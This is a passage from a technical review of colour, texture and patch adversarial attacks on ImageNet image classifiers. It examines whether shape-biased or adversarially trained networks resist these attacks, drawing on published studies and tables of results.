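Hosseini and Poovendran judged by eye that their recoloured objects were recognisable. In *SCOOTER* (2025), Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues later showed images from this attack to 74 people, who each rated 50 attacked photographs and 50 real ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The real photographs averaged +0.92 and the attacked ones −1.06. The researchers had set 0.2 as the largest gap they would treat as practically no difference, so the attack failed this test by a wide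 margin. The other five attacks tested also failed, including the learned recolouring attack of Bhattad and colleagues, whose images averaged −1.67.

These ratings show that people notice the changes, not that they mistake the object. Participants were told to count unnatural colouring as modification, so someone looking at an obviously recoloured lizard should have answered "modified" even if the lizard was perfectly clear. Fazlija and colleagues separately require that people give the altered image the same label and that they not notice the alteration. The texture-bias explanation, like any explanation of a semantic attack, requires only the first of these.

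The first requirement is very plausibly met for most changes of hue, but the ratings did not test this. Having people name the objects in successfully attacked images would test it directly. This test would matter most for classes that people distinguish partly by colour, such as closely related birds, where a change of hue could change the correct answer.

The attack was also far less effective in this study than on CIFAR-10. With the same limit of 1,000 tries, it fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 14.2% of ImageNet photographs, whereas the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had failed on about 90% of the images it originally classified correctly. The comparison is not quite fair, because Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that their network classified with high confidence, which are harder to attack. Still, we can't assume that ImageNet networks would fail as often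 as the CIFAR-10 network did.

Fazlija and colleagues say the successful images tend towards subtle, greyish colours. If so, the attack may succeed on this network partly by weakening a useful colour cue rather than adding a misleading one.

### Hue rotation and shape bias

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, tested how missing and wrong colours affect the same networks. They used distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the class probabilities of a "teacher". The teacher had learned from event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. Event cameras record changes in brightness, so they capture moving edges but no colour. The student received the ordinary colour versions of the photographs.

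The comparison covered nine ResNet-34 networks. One was an ordinary network, and two were students of the event-camera teacher, one of which also learned from the correct labels. Three more were students of teachers trained on colour, greyscale or black-and-white photographs. The other three were trained on adversarial images, on noisy images, or on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together. This last network is different from the SIN-trained network of Geirhos and colleagues, which had a much higher shape bias.

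Kihara and colleagues report average accuracy under hue rotation for six of these networks, which are shown in the table. Their average covers ten angles, including no rotation. The last column excludes the unrotated images and gives the average over the other nine angles.

| Network | Shape bias | Original colours | Greyscale | Rotated hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 73.9% | 62.4% | 60.5% |
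| Trained with noise | 25.8% | 74.4% | 63.3% | 61.3% |
| Event student, with labels | 37.5% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 42.8% | 72.2% | 62.5% | 61.2% |
| Event student, teacher only | 48.7% | 53.5% | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 57.2% | 66.0% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

The ordinary network lost 11.5 points in greyscale, so it depends on colour. Geirhos and colleagues probably found no such loss because their test was easier. It had 16 broad categories and only photographs that all their networks had classified correctly. Colour is likely to matter more when a network has to choose among 1,000 classes, many of them closely related.

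Wrong hues lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 13.4 points on average, only about 2 points more than greyscale did, and some of that difference may come from the brightness changes that hue rotation causes. Some hues may still be strongly misleading, since Kihara and colleagues report that the ordinary network's accuracy drops sharply at certain angles. Their test used the same fixed angles for every photograph, so it doesn't measure how these networks would perform against an attacker, who can search for the worst angle for each one.

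Shape bias poorly predicts resistance to colour changes in this table. The adversarially trained network has the highest shape bias but loses the most accuracy under rotated hues, 17.1 points. Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses fine texture and may leave the network more dependent on colour. Adding Stylized-ImageNet to the training data doubled shape bias but reduced the accuracy loss only from 13.4 to 11.0 points.

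Colour robustness can also improve with little change in shape bias. The greyscale teacher's student, which is not in the table, had a shape bias of 25.1%, close to the ordinary network's, but lost only about 5 points on greyscale images. In another experiment, a student whose teacher was trained on edge drawings had a shape bias of 27.0% and averaged about 65.5% over the rotated hues, the best result. The obvious similarity between the two teachers is that neither was trained on colour images. This counts against using texture bias to explain colour attacks and supports treating dependence on colour as a separate property.

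The event student trained only by its teacher lost just 1.2 points under rotated hues, but it was less accurate than the ordinary network at every stage, including after rotation. The event student that also learned from labels is the better evidence, since it started 4.2 points behind the ordinary network but beat it by 4.4 points on rotated images. That advantage shrank to 1.8 points when the researchers retrained both networks with a stronger recipe.

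Kihara and colleagues also examined two networks to find where the resistance to hue changes arises. They displayed the early layers' responses as they rotated an image's hue, and marked the filters whose responses changed substantially. The ordinary network had many such filters from the first layer on, while the event student trained only by its teacher had very few. The student's early layers seem to discard most information about hue.

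That result does not explain the better accuracy of the other event student, whose responses they did not display. They also measured how closely each first-layer filter's weights for red, green and blue correlate, since a filter that treats all three alike responds to brightness and not to hue. The average correlation was 0.747 for the student trained only by its teacher, but 0.544 for the student that also learned from labels, close to the ordinary network's 0.549. This second student therefore probably becomes less sensitive to hue in later layers, or in ways that this average does not capture. For the adversarially trained network and the one trained with Stylized-ImageNet, the only evidence on hue is accuracy, so it is unknown whether their early layers respond to hue differently from an ordinary network's.

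## Recolouring and texture-transfer attacks on ImageNet networks

Applying a single shift of hue and saturation to a whole photograph rarely makes an ImageNet network predict a class the attacker has chosen. Bhattad and colleagues tried this attack, which comes from Hosseini and Poovendran, with a target class for each image, and it succeeded 1.20% of the time. Their own attacks give the attacker much more freedom. The colour attack, cAdv, can change different parts of a photograph in different ways, and the texture attack, tAdv, adds texture from a second photograph. Both make the attacked network predict the target class almost every time. Bhattad and colleagues take this as a sign that classifiers depend heavily on colour and texture.

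The test photographs came from ten very different ImageNet classes, including tarantula, hyena, umbrella, pretzel and photocopier. The classifier labelled every photograph correctly before the attack.

### Steering a colorization network

A colorization network adds plausible colours to a greyscale photograph. cAdv uses an existing one that also accepts colour hints from a person, who might put a red dot on an umbrella and let the network spread the red up to the umbrella's edges. The network's inputs are the lightness of every pixel, X_L; the colour hints, X_ab; and a mask, M, which marks where the hints are.

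cAdv puts an optimiser in the person's place. Write C for the colorization network, F for the classifier and t for the target class. The optimiser looks for the hints and mask that minimise

J(F(C(X_L, X_ab, M)), t)

Here J is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class. J is about 4.6 when p is 1% and about 0.1 when p is 90%. An attacker who knows both networks can calculate how a small change in any hint would affect J, and can adjust all the hints at once. The search ends when the classifier predicts the target class and its confidence has levelled off.

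For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the hints and mask contain about 150,000 adjustable values, while the hue attack adjusts only two. The larger number of adjustable values, together with knowledge of the classifier's weights, probably explains most of the difference in success.

To keep the colours believable, the attack starts from 50 hints that carry the photograph's real colours. It groups the pixels into eight clusters by colour and takes the hints from the clusters whose colours the colorization network predicts with the most certainty. A road, which is nearly always grey, therefore tends to stay grey, while an umbrella, which could be any colour, can change. Taking hints from more clusters makes the pictures more realistic but weakens the attack on other networks.

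The colorization network in cAdv receives the original lightness and predicts only colour, so the attack leaves the pattern of light and dark in fur or brickwork almost unchanged. It therefore isolates colour better than shifting the hue, which can change an object's brightness. A preference for surface patterns of light and dark cannot explain why cAdv works, so the classifier must be responding to colour, or to the new patches of colour that the attack creates.

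### Adding texture from another photograph

tAdv describes texture with a Gram matrix, the table of correlations between filters that Geirhos and colleagues also used to make their cue-conflict images. Suppose one filter responds to dark creases and another to grey skin, and consider only four positions in an image. If both filters respond with strength 1 at positions 1 and 3 and not at all elsewhere, their entry in the matrix is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the creases are at positions 1 and 3 but the grey is at 2 and 4, the entry is 0. Moving creases and grey together to positions 2 and 4 gives 2 again, because the matrix ignores position.

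An ordinary Gram matrix pairs filters within one layer. tAdv pairs filters in one layer with filters in a deeper one, whose coarser map it first enlarges to the same size:

G_ij = Σ_p f_i,p g_j,p

where f_i,p is the response of filter i in the shallower layer at position p, and g_j,p is the enlarged response of filter j in the deeper layer. This records, for example, which fine lines tend to occur inside which larger patches. Bhattad and colleagues found that it gave more natural pictures than the ordinary version. They computed it from five depths of VGG-19, an existing image classifier.

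The attack then changes the pixels of the photograph to reduce a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α L_texture + β J

L_texture measures how far the Gram matrices of the altered photograph are from those of the texture photograph. J is the same classification loss as in cAdv. The standard setting is α = 250 and β = 0.001. The researchers chose these weights so that the texture loss would influence the pixels more than the classification loss, though this can't be inferred from the weights alone because the two losses are on different scales.

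tAdv drops the condition that preserves a picture's layout in ordinary style transfer, and it avoids repainting the photograph by stopping after 14 small steps. A stronger version runs up to three rounds of 14 steps and stops early if the classifier's confidence in the target exceeds 0.9.

The choice of texture photograph also affects how visible the change is. To make a network classify a beacon as a nautilus, tAdv uses the nautilus photograph whose features are closest to those of the beacon photograph, so the Gram matrices have to change less. A randomly chosen photograph leaves more obvious marks.

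### Success on the attacked network and on others

In white-box attacks on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, cAdv produced the target class in 99.7 to 100% of attempts and tAdv in 98.0 to 99.8%. These rates provide little evidence about colour or texture, because BIM, a standard norm-bounded attack that adds neither, also reached 100% on ResNet-50. An optimiser with access to a classifier's weights will nearly always find a change that works, whatever kind of change is allowed.

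Transfer attacks are more informative. The table shows how often images made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled two other networks. CW is another standard attack that keeps pixel changes small, and the pixel-shifting attack moves pixels slightly.

| Attack | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 17.3% | 13.0% |
| CW | 16.5% | 11.0% |
| Pixel shifting | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| cAdv | 28.6% | 31.0% |
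| tAdv | 24.5% | 34.8% |

Colour and texture changes transfer better than the others here, but they are also larger. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the largest change to any pixel averages about 0.05 for BIM, 0.20 for tAdv and 0.45 for cAdv. Bhattad and colleagues attribute the better transfer to large, structured changes. A fair test of texture's role would compare tAdv with a patternless change of the same size.

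The texture-bias explanation would predict the high rate for tAdv on VGG-19, because VGG-16, a close relative, had the strongest texture bias of the four networks in the original cue-conflict test. But tAdv computes its texture loss from VGG-19's own features, which could easily make that network more vulnerable. cAdv, which adds no texture from another photograph, also transferred best to VGG-19.

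### How much of tAdv's success comes from texture

In the white-box attacks, the source of the added texture made almost no difference to the success rate. The paper's appendix compares texture from a random photograph with texture from a carefully matched photograph from the target class. On ResNet-50, the attack produced the target class in 99.7% of attempts with the random photograph and 98.0% with the matched one. Both figures were 99.7% on DenseNet-121, and on VGG-19 they were 96.2% and 99.5% respectively. If the texture were responsible for these results, nautilus texture should push a beacon towards "nautilus", and texture from an unrelated photograph should push it somewhere else. The classification loss must therefore mostly determine the predicted class.

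Another appendix table gives the success rate on ResNet-50 for different weights, including β = 0, which removes the classification loss altogether:

| β | α = 250 | α = 500 | α = 750 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (texture loss alone) | 25.00% | 99.61% | 98.55% | 95.92% |
| 0.0001 | 99.88% | 99.61% | 98.55% | 95.92% |
| 0.001 | 97.99% | 99.27% | 99.66% | 99.50% |
| 0.01 | 96.26% | 95.42% | 96.32% | 96.59% |

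There are good reasons to doubt the top row's figures for the three higher weights. If they are accurate, the row is excellent evidence for the texture explanation, because texture alone would be enough to produce the target class in over 95% of attempts at those weights, without using ResNet-50's outputs.

These figures match those in the row below to two decimal places. At α = 250, a classification weight of 0.0001 raises success from 25% to 99.88%, so it would be odd for the same weight to have no effect at α = 500. One of the two rows may contain a copying error.

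The jump from 25% to 99.61% is also hard to explain. When β is 0, α multiplies the whole objective, and doubling an objective does not change which image minimises it. A larger α could still help if it made the optimiser take longer steps or stop later, but that would be a side effect of how the optimiser is implemented rather than a result of giving texture more weight relative to another term.

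The high figures also fit badly with the transfer results. Without the classification loss, the attack does not use ResNet-50, except perhaps to choose the texture photograph, so it should fool other ImageNet networks about as often as it fools ResNet-50. Yet an ordinary ResNet-152 misclassified only 19.1% of the images made with α = 1,000, in one round and with the classification loss included.

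The 25% figure at α = 250 is much more believable. It is close to the 20 to 35% success of tAdv images on networks they were not fitted to. A simple explanation for both would be that the texture change fools many networks on roughly a quarter of images, and the classification loss accounts for the remaining successes on the network the images were fitted to. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't make clear whether a transferred image had to be classified as the target class or only misclassified.

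The network classified these photographs correctly before the attack, so the 25% rate at which the new texture changed its answer to the class the texture came from is still a real effect. The texture-bias explanation predicts this kind of error. However, the deepest VGG-19 layer used here responds to fairly large structures, so the "texture" may include parts of objects, such as an eye or a handle.

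The effects of JPEG compression and smoothing also suggest that tAdv relies partly on fine detail. Compressing the tAdv images at quality 75, which leaves textures such as fur recognisable, cut the share that ResNet-50 misclassified from 99.0% to 32.9%. Smoothing alone, over 3-by-3-pixel squares, cut it to 38.9%. If the classifier had been responding mainly to a visible change in texture, neither treatment should have reduced the errors much.

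The surface changes little to the eye. Bhattad and colleagues describe the alterations as imperceptible and high-frequency, meaning that they vary over short distances. They conclude that even an invisible change of texture can make a classifier fail. In the image of the cat with elephant skin, by contrast, anyone can see the hide. An attacked beacon still looks to people as if it has a beacon's surface, so a network that relied on visible texture should still classify it as a beacon.

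The white-box success of tAdv fits a general sensitivity to fine patterns as well as it fits texture bias. A tiny change in texture may change the output of a network that relies heavily on it, but BIM also makes tiny, fine-grained changes, without copying any texture, and succeeds just as often on the attacked network.

### Colours that go with a class

The paper's best evidence for a link between colour and class comes from another version of cAdv, which omits the hints and alters the colorization network's weights. This removes the constraint of the network's bias towards natural colours. The resulting pictures look unrealistic, but they give some idea of which colours the classifier associates with a class.

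This version produced the green tint in pictures altered to be classified as "golf cart" and the blue road in a picture of a car altered to be classified as "tench". The optimiser was guided only by the classifier's response to each change and had no photographs of golf carts or tench to copy, so the green and blue probably reflect something the classifier had learned. This supports the separate premise needed to explain colour attacks, that a wrong colour can count as evidence for a wrong class.

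The evidence consists of a few illustrated examples. Bhattad and colleagues say that such colours appear "in many cases" but do not count them or measure how common each colour is in the training photographs. They suggest that the classifier mistook the blue road for the sea, although the tench is a freshwater fish. They also did not test the classifier on a road painted plain blue, which would show whether blue is enough without the optimiser's other changes.

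All the success rates for cAdv come from the version with hints, where the link between colours and classes is weaker. That version may instead fool the classifier with unfamiliar patches that differ in colour but not in lightness. So cAdv's near-perfect success can't be attributed to learned associations, such as the one between green and golf carts, even if those associations exist.

### What people noticed

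According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), a later paper on recolouring, colour attacks usually look more natural than texture attacks because people are less likely to notice when whole groups of pixels change together. The user study by Bhattad and colleagues also suggests that colour attacks look more natural. They showed online workers an attacked photograph and a real one for three seconds and asked which was realistic. A score of 0.5 means workers chose the attacked photograph as often as the real one.

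cAdv scored between 0.427 and 0.476, depending on how many colour clusters it anchored, and tAdv between 0.406 and 0.433. BIM and CW scored about 0.5. When the researchers let BIM change pixels by up to 0.21, close to tAdv's largest change, its score fell to 0.355. That comparison favours tAdv somewhat, since BIM's overall change at this setting, measured across all pixels, was nearly three times as large.

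The workers probably did not compare each attacked photograph with its own original. The study used 200 attacked images per attack but 600 different pairs, so most pairs must have combined different photographs. The scores for single classes also suggest this. BIM images of mergansers, a kind of duck, scored 0.75 and those of photocopiers 0.27, although the noise was hardly visible in either, so workers seem to have judged ducks more realistic than photocopiers. Such pairs make recolouring harder to detect, because a recoloured umbrella is harder to spot beside a sandbar than beside the same umbrella in its real colours.

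This may help explain why the same colour attack did so badly in the study by Fazlija and colleagues, where participants looked for signs of modification rather than choosing the more realistic of two photographs. Neither study asked people to name the object. The omission hardly matters for tAdv, because it makes so little visible change, and people very likely still recognise an umbrella that cAdv has recoloured.

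### The adversarially trained ResNet-152

The researchers did not test a network trained to prefer shape, but they made one relevant comparison. They measured how often an ordinary ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained ResNet-152 misclassified images fitted to ResNet-50.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| CW | 1.1% | 1.4% |
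| Pixel shifting | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| cAdv, 1 cluster anchored | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| cAdv, 2 clusters | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| cAdv, 4 clusters | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| cAdv, 8 clusters | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| tAdv, α = 250, one round | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| tAdv, α = 250, up to three rounds | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| tAdv, α = 1,000, one round | 19.1% | 5.6% |
| tAdv, α = 1,000, up to three rounds | 22.3% | 6.9% |

Adversarial training removed more than two-thirds of the errors under every version of tAdv but had little overall effect on errors under cAdv. Bhattad and colleagues note that cAdv withstands adversarial training, but they don't connect this difference between the attacks to texture bias, so what follows is this report's interpretation of their figures.

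The contrast fits the texture-bias explanation rather well. Adversarial training tends to raise shape bias, as it did for the network tested by Kihara and colleagues. A network that relies less on texture should resist texture attacks better, but there is no reason to expect it to resist colour attacks better too. Kihara and colleagues' network was likewise no better than an ordinary one at handling rotated hues.

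Resistance to fine detail of any kind would produce the same pattern. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small, fine-grained changes like tAdv's, while cAdv's are large and smooth. The pixel-shifting attack helps to separate the two explanations, because it copies no texture from another photograph, yet the error rate under it also fell by about two-thirds, to the same 1.4% as BIM and CW. That 1.4% is probably the few photographs that the network gets wrong without any attack. The overall size of the changes is a less likely explanation, because the strongest version of tAdv changed the pixels more in total than cAdv did with four or eight clusters anchored, but still fooled the adversarially trained network less often.

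The comparison has other weaknesses. The adversarially trained network came already trained from another researcher, and it may differ from the ordinary one in more than its adversarial training. Nobody measured the shape bias of either network. The images were fitted to ResNet-50, so a low transfer rate may reflect that fit rather than the target network's resistance to the attack. Oddly, BIM images fooled the ordinary ResNet-152 only 1.1% of the time, compared with 17.3% for DenseNet-121, even though ResNet-152 belongs to the same family as ResNet-50. The researchers may have counted errors differently in the two tests, or this particular ResNet-152 may be unusually hard to fool.

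The SIN-trained network of Geirhos and colleagues is also a ResNet-50, so it would have allowed a much cleaner comparison with the ordinary one. A fair test would have fitted tAdv to DenseNet-121, using photographs that both ResNet-50s classify correctly, and then tried the resulting images on both. Other researchers later tried cAdv on shape-trained networks, but texture bias gives a clear prediction only for the texture attack.

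## Textured patches against networks trained for shape

The texture that tAdv adds is too faint to see, so it is hard to tell whether a network is responding to texture or to fine detail in general. In PatchAttack, Yang and colleagues instead paste small, plainly visible squares of texture, such as leopard texture, onto a photograph and leave the other pixels alone, so most of the object's outline usually stays in view. They also ran the attack on a network trained to prefer shape, which directly tests the prediction that such networks resist texture attacks better.

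### Choosing and placing the textures

The attack draws on a dictionary of 30,000 texture pictures, 30 for each ImageNet class. To build it, Yang and colleagues kept only the regions of ImageNet's training photographs that most influenced VGG-19's classification. They described the texture of those regions with Gram matrices and sorted the descriptions for each class into 30 groups. An optimiser then turned each group's average into a picture, starting from random noise.

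The attack places the patches by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn more reward. For each patch, the program chooses one of the class's textures, which part of it to cut out, and where to place it on the photograph. In a targeted attack, the reward is ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the target class. If one patch does not fool the network, the program adds another, up to a limit. The search starts over for every photograph and every network.

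Yang and colleagues attacked four ordinary networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNeXt-50 and MobileNetV2. They left out VGG-19 because they had used it to make the dictionary. The targeted attack used up to ten patches, each covering 4% of the image (about 45 by 45 pixels in a 224 by 224 image). It produced the target class for at least 99.7% of 1,000 photographs, and the patches covered about 10% of the image on average. Untargeted attacks with 2% patches covered about 3% of the image and cut accuracy to 0.5% or less.

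### Grey, coloured and textured patches

Yang and colleagues also tried plain patches, which give some idea of how much the texture contributes. For these, the program places three rectangles and chooses their sizes, with a penalty for covering more of the image. In one version the rectangles are all grey, and in the other the program also picks their colours. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, which classified 72.8% of the photographs correctly before the attack.

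| Patches | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Area covered | Targeted success | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.0% | 6.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Single colours | 0.0% | 5.4% | 25.9% | 18.5% |
| Textured, 4% each | 0.3% | 5.1% | 99.7% | 10.0% |

The untargeted success of PatchAttack is poor evidence for texture bias, because grey rectangular patches fooled the network just as reliably. The untargeted attack needed fewer queries with textured patches, 1,137 per image against 9,659 for grey ones. But the search for grey patches probably spent many of its queries trying to shrink them, while textured patches have a fixed size and their search can stop at the first success.

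The targeted results are much better evidence. Using textures instead of single colours raised the success rate from 25.9% to 99.7%. The search method does not explain the gain, because the rate was still 24.8% with single colours and 99.8% with textures when Yang and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with an older form of random search.

These errors moved towards the class of the added texture, as the texture-bias explanation predicts. They are also stronger evidence for it than tAdv's errors, because the attacker could only choose and place ready-made textures, not adjust single pixels to suit the network. The missing control is a targeted attack with textures from a class other than the target. A patterned patch gives the search more options than a plain one, and some of the gain may come from that variety. If leopard texture could produce "teapot" nearly as often as "leopard",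 the class of the texture would matter much less than these figures suggest.

### The shape-trained network

Yang and colleagues then used only textured patches to attack what they call the Shape-Network, one of the networks released by Geirhos and colleagues. In the table, "outcome" means remaining accuracy for untargeted attacks and success rate for targeted ones. Each pair of figures gives the ordinary ResNet-50 first and the Shape-Network second.

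| Attack | Outcome | Area covered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, up to 4 patches of 4% | 0.3% / 0.5% | 5.06% / 5.19% | 1,137 / 1,242 |
| Untargeted, up to 8 patches of 2% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 3.10% / 3.17% | 983 / 1,031 |
| Targeted, up to 10 patches of 2% | 97.6% / 96.3% | 7.80% / 8.36% | 15,728 / 17,443 |
| Targeted, up to 10 patches of 4% | 99.7% / 100% | 9.97% / 10.31% | 8,643 / 9,229 |
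| Targeted, up to 10 patches of 10% | 100% / 100% | 15.36% / 15.52% | 3,747 / 3,822 |

(For the second row, the paper gives the Shape-Network's patches as 10% each, but the average area of 3.17% rules that out. They were presumably the same 2% patches.)

The Shape-Network needed slightly more area and more queries in every row. This is the direction the texture-bias explanation predicts, but the increase in queries was only 2 to 11%. ResNeXt-50, an ordinary network, took more queries than the Shape-Network in both untargeted attacks. Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that they saw no added robustness, which they call interesting because the attack is based on texture and largely preserves the object's shape.

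The Shape-Network almost certainly preferred texture, which makes the result much less surprising. Yang and colleagues say only that it was trained on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), but its accuracy before the attack, which they report as 73.7% in their table and 77.7% in their text, helps to identify it. Both figures are far too high for the network trained on SIN alone (60.2%) but plausible for the other two released networks, the one trained on SIN and ImageNet together (74.6%) and Shape-ResNet (76.7%). Shape-ResNet is more likely, given its name. The ordinary ResNet-50 also scored about three points lower on Yang and colleagues' sample than on the full test set, and a similar drop would put Shape-ResNet at about 73.4%.

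Neither candidate has much shape bias. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a shape bias of 34.7% for the network trained on both datasets and 20.5% for Shape-ResNet, which is no higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) likewise reports a texture bias of 79.7% for a SIN-trained network after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

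So the experiment does not count against the texture-bias explanation. A real test would have used the SIN-trained network.

### An adversarially trained network

PatchAttack's best evidence on the first prediction may come from a different network. Yang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-152 that had extra layers to smooth out noise in its internal responses. They chose it as a strong defence against norm-bounded attacks and did not discuss its shape bias, which adversarial training tends to raise.

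This network resisted textured patches somewhat better than the ordinary ResNet-50. In targeted attacks with 2% patches, success fell from 97.6% to 84.0%. With 4% patches it fell only from 99.7% to 94.6%, but the attack needed 61% more queries and covered 13.4% of the image, up from 10.0%.

The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary network against single-coloured patches. An untargeted attack reduced its accuracy to zero while covering 0.48% of the image on average, compared with 5.4% for the ordinary network. Targeted attacks with single colours also succeeded more often, at 38.3% versus 25.9%, while covering about a third as much area.

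In the images of Bhattad and colleagues, adversarial training similarly helped against added texture but not against recolouring. The pattern is more believable because the two attacks work so differently. The comparison is still loose, because the two networks differ in size and design as well as in training, and the adversarially trained one started from a lower accuracy of 61.6%. Nobody measured that network's shape bias either.

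### Optimised patches on the SIN-trained network

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked the SIN-trained network in *Shape Matters*, but with a different kind of patch. Their white-box attack places a patch at a random fixed spot and uses the network's weights to adjust every pixel in it. It also adjusts the patch's outline, which starts as a circle. They tested the attack on all three released networks and on two debiased networks, which were trained on images with conflicting shape and texture, using both the shape label and the texture label.

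The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each network misclassified before the attack and with patches covering up to 0.5%, 1% and 3% of the image.

| Network | Before attack | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIN-trained | 20.3% | 74.1% | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| SIN and ImageNet together | 3.5% | 48.1% | 75.6% | 96.3% |
| Shape-ResNet | 2.1% | 44.3% | 70.1% | 95.1% |
| Debiased ResNet-50 | 2.3% | 46.6% | 68.6% | 94.7% |
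| Debiased ResNet-152 | 2.1% | 37.4% | 61.8% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 0% | 52.2% | 78.8% | 97.9% |

The network with by far the most shape bias was the easiest to fool. Its higher error rate before the attack explains only part of the gap. Assuming that photographs misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the smallest patches fooled this network on about 68% of the rest, compared with 46% for the network trained on both datasets and 43% for Shape-ResNet.

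Chen and colleagues' figures do not support their reason for expecting this, which was that a network sensitive to shape would be sensitive to a patch with an optimised outline. Ordinary circular patches of about 0.5% already fooled the SIN-trained network on 70.1% of photographs, and optimising the outline added only 4.0 points, compared with 7.4 for the ordinary ResNet-152. The SIN-trained network's predictions on ordinary photographs may simply be less confident, and so easier to change.

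These results show that a strong shape bias gives no general protection against patches, but they are weaker evidence about texture attacks. Chen and colleagues regard the contents of a patch as a kind of texture, but an optimiser that can set every pixel need not produce a repeating pattern or anything like the surface of a known object. The comparison also lacks an ordinary ResNet-50, and ordinary networks vary a great deal. Chen and colleagues report in their appendix that the smallest patches fooled VGG-19 on 78.6% of photographs, slightly more than for the SIN-trained network. VGG-19 probably has a strong texture bias, like VGG-16, so networks with very different shape biases can be about equally vulnerable to these patches.

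The two ResNet-152s are the best-matched pair in the table. Debiased training cut errors under the smallest patches from 52.2% to 37.4%, but most of that advantage was gone once patch size reached 3%. Chen and colleagues describe the debiased networks as basically no harder to fool than normal ones, which is fair for the larger patches but not for the smallest.

### Preference on fixed images and resistance to a search

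A network's shape bias is measured on a fixed set of images that were not altered to fool that particular network. An attacker, however, can keep changing an image until the network makes a mistake. A network can therefore rely more on shape than on texture and still fail under attack.

A preference for shape makes an attack with a textured patch harder but does not rule it out. If a network gives shape four times the weight of texture, the shape class leads by 4 to 1 on a cue-conflict image where both cues have strength 1. An attacker can reverse that result with a texture that has more than four times the usual effect. If the patch also covers half of the evidence for the object's shape, a texture with just over twice the usual effect is enough.

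An attack can have similar success rates on two networks even when one is much harder to fool. Suppose 1 in 100 random patch placements fools an ordinary network and 1 in 300 fools a shape-biased one. After 1,000 random tries, the attack would succeed on practically every image for the ordinary network (1 − 0.99^1000) and on about 96% for the other. Query counts show the difference better, since the attacker would need 100 tries on average for one network and 300 for the other. PatchAttack's search learns as it goes, so its query counts won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but a much more resistant network should still take many more queries. The Shape-Network took hardly any more, so it was not much more robust to the attack.

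Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how much it matters to fit a patch to the network it attacks. They made one fixed patch per class with a white-box attack on VGG-19, and on that network the patches produced the target class 98.2% of the time. The same patches never worked on ResNet-50, and they worked at most 1.7% of the time on the other three networks. Yang and colleagues take this to show that their texture dictionary is superior, but the dictionary attack used thousands of queries to each new network, while the fixed patches used none.

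A fairer comparison would place dictionary textures at random, without any search, and count how often each network predicted the texture's class. Testing patches made for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the SIN-trained network would also help. Both tests would measure how much an added texture affects a network's predictions when the patch was not fitted to that network.

### Hidden parts and second objects

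A patch also hides what is beneath it. If an object fills a quarter of a photograph, patches covering 10% of the image could hide 40% of the object. They could also cover the most informative part, such as an animal's head, while leaving most of the object's outline intact. The success of grey patches suggests that covering the right parts of an image is enough for an untargeted attack. Covering parts at random is much less effective. Chen and colleagues found that a plain white circle over 3% of the image fooled a ResNet-152 on only 3.3% of photographs.

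In a targeted attack, the patch must add evidence for the new class, and that evidence may not be purely texture. The dictionary comes from the regions most useful to VGG-19, and its textures, like tAdv's, may include parts of objects, such as eyes. A shape-biased network might therefore respond to a patch as it would to part of a second object. Yang and colleagues did not ask people to name the objects in the attacked photographs, though most of the objects were probably still recognisable behind patches of this size.

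The strength of a patch may depend less on texture than on how much one small region can influence the network's output. Chen and colleagues tested a BagNet-17, which uses only small squares of the image, with PatchGuard, a defence that limits the influence of any one region. Patches covering 2% of the image raised its error rate only from 24.8% to 32.7%, while similar patches raised an ordinary ResNet-152's error rate from 0% to 93.1%. The defended BagNet's resistance came with more errors on unaltered photographs, but it resisted patches far better than the SIN-trained network, even though it cannot recognise an object's outline.

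## Small pixel attacks on networks with more or less shape bias

To tell whether shape bias protects against texture attacks in particular, we need to know how the same networks perform under norm-bounded attacks. We can also use the results to test Hermann and colleagues' broader suggestion that texture bias contributes to adversarial vulnerability in general.

### One pattern for every photograph

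Most norm-bounded attacks compute a new pattern for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every photograph. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, made such patterns for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for the three retrained versions released by Geirhos and colleagues. For each network they looked for the pattern δ that maximises

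Σ_i L(x_i + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the network's classification loss on photograph x_i, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. For each batch of photographs, the search changes δ by a small step in the direction that would raise their total loss. In the main tests ε was 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 4% of the range.

Each network misclassified 88 to 92% of the photographs when its own pattern was added. These rates include photographs that the network got wrong even without the pattern, which matters for the SIN-trained network because its error rate was about 40% before any attack. The last three columns of the table therefore give the share of originally correct answers that each pattern made wrong. These shares are calculated from Co and colleagues' error rates, assuming that photographs misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified. The shape bias figures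 come from the other studies described earlier.

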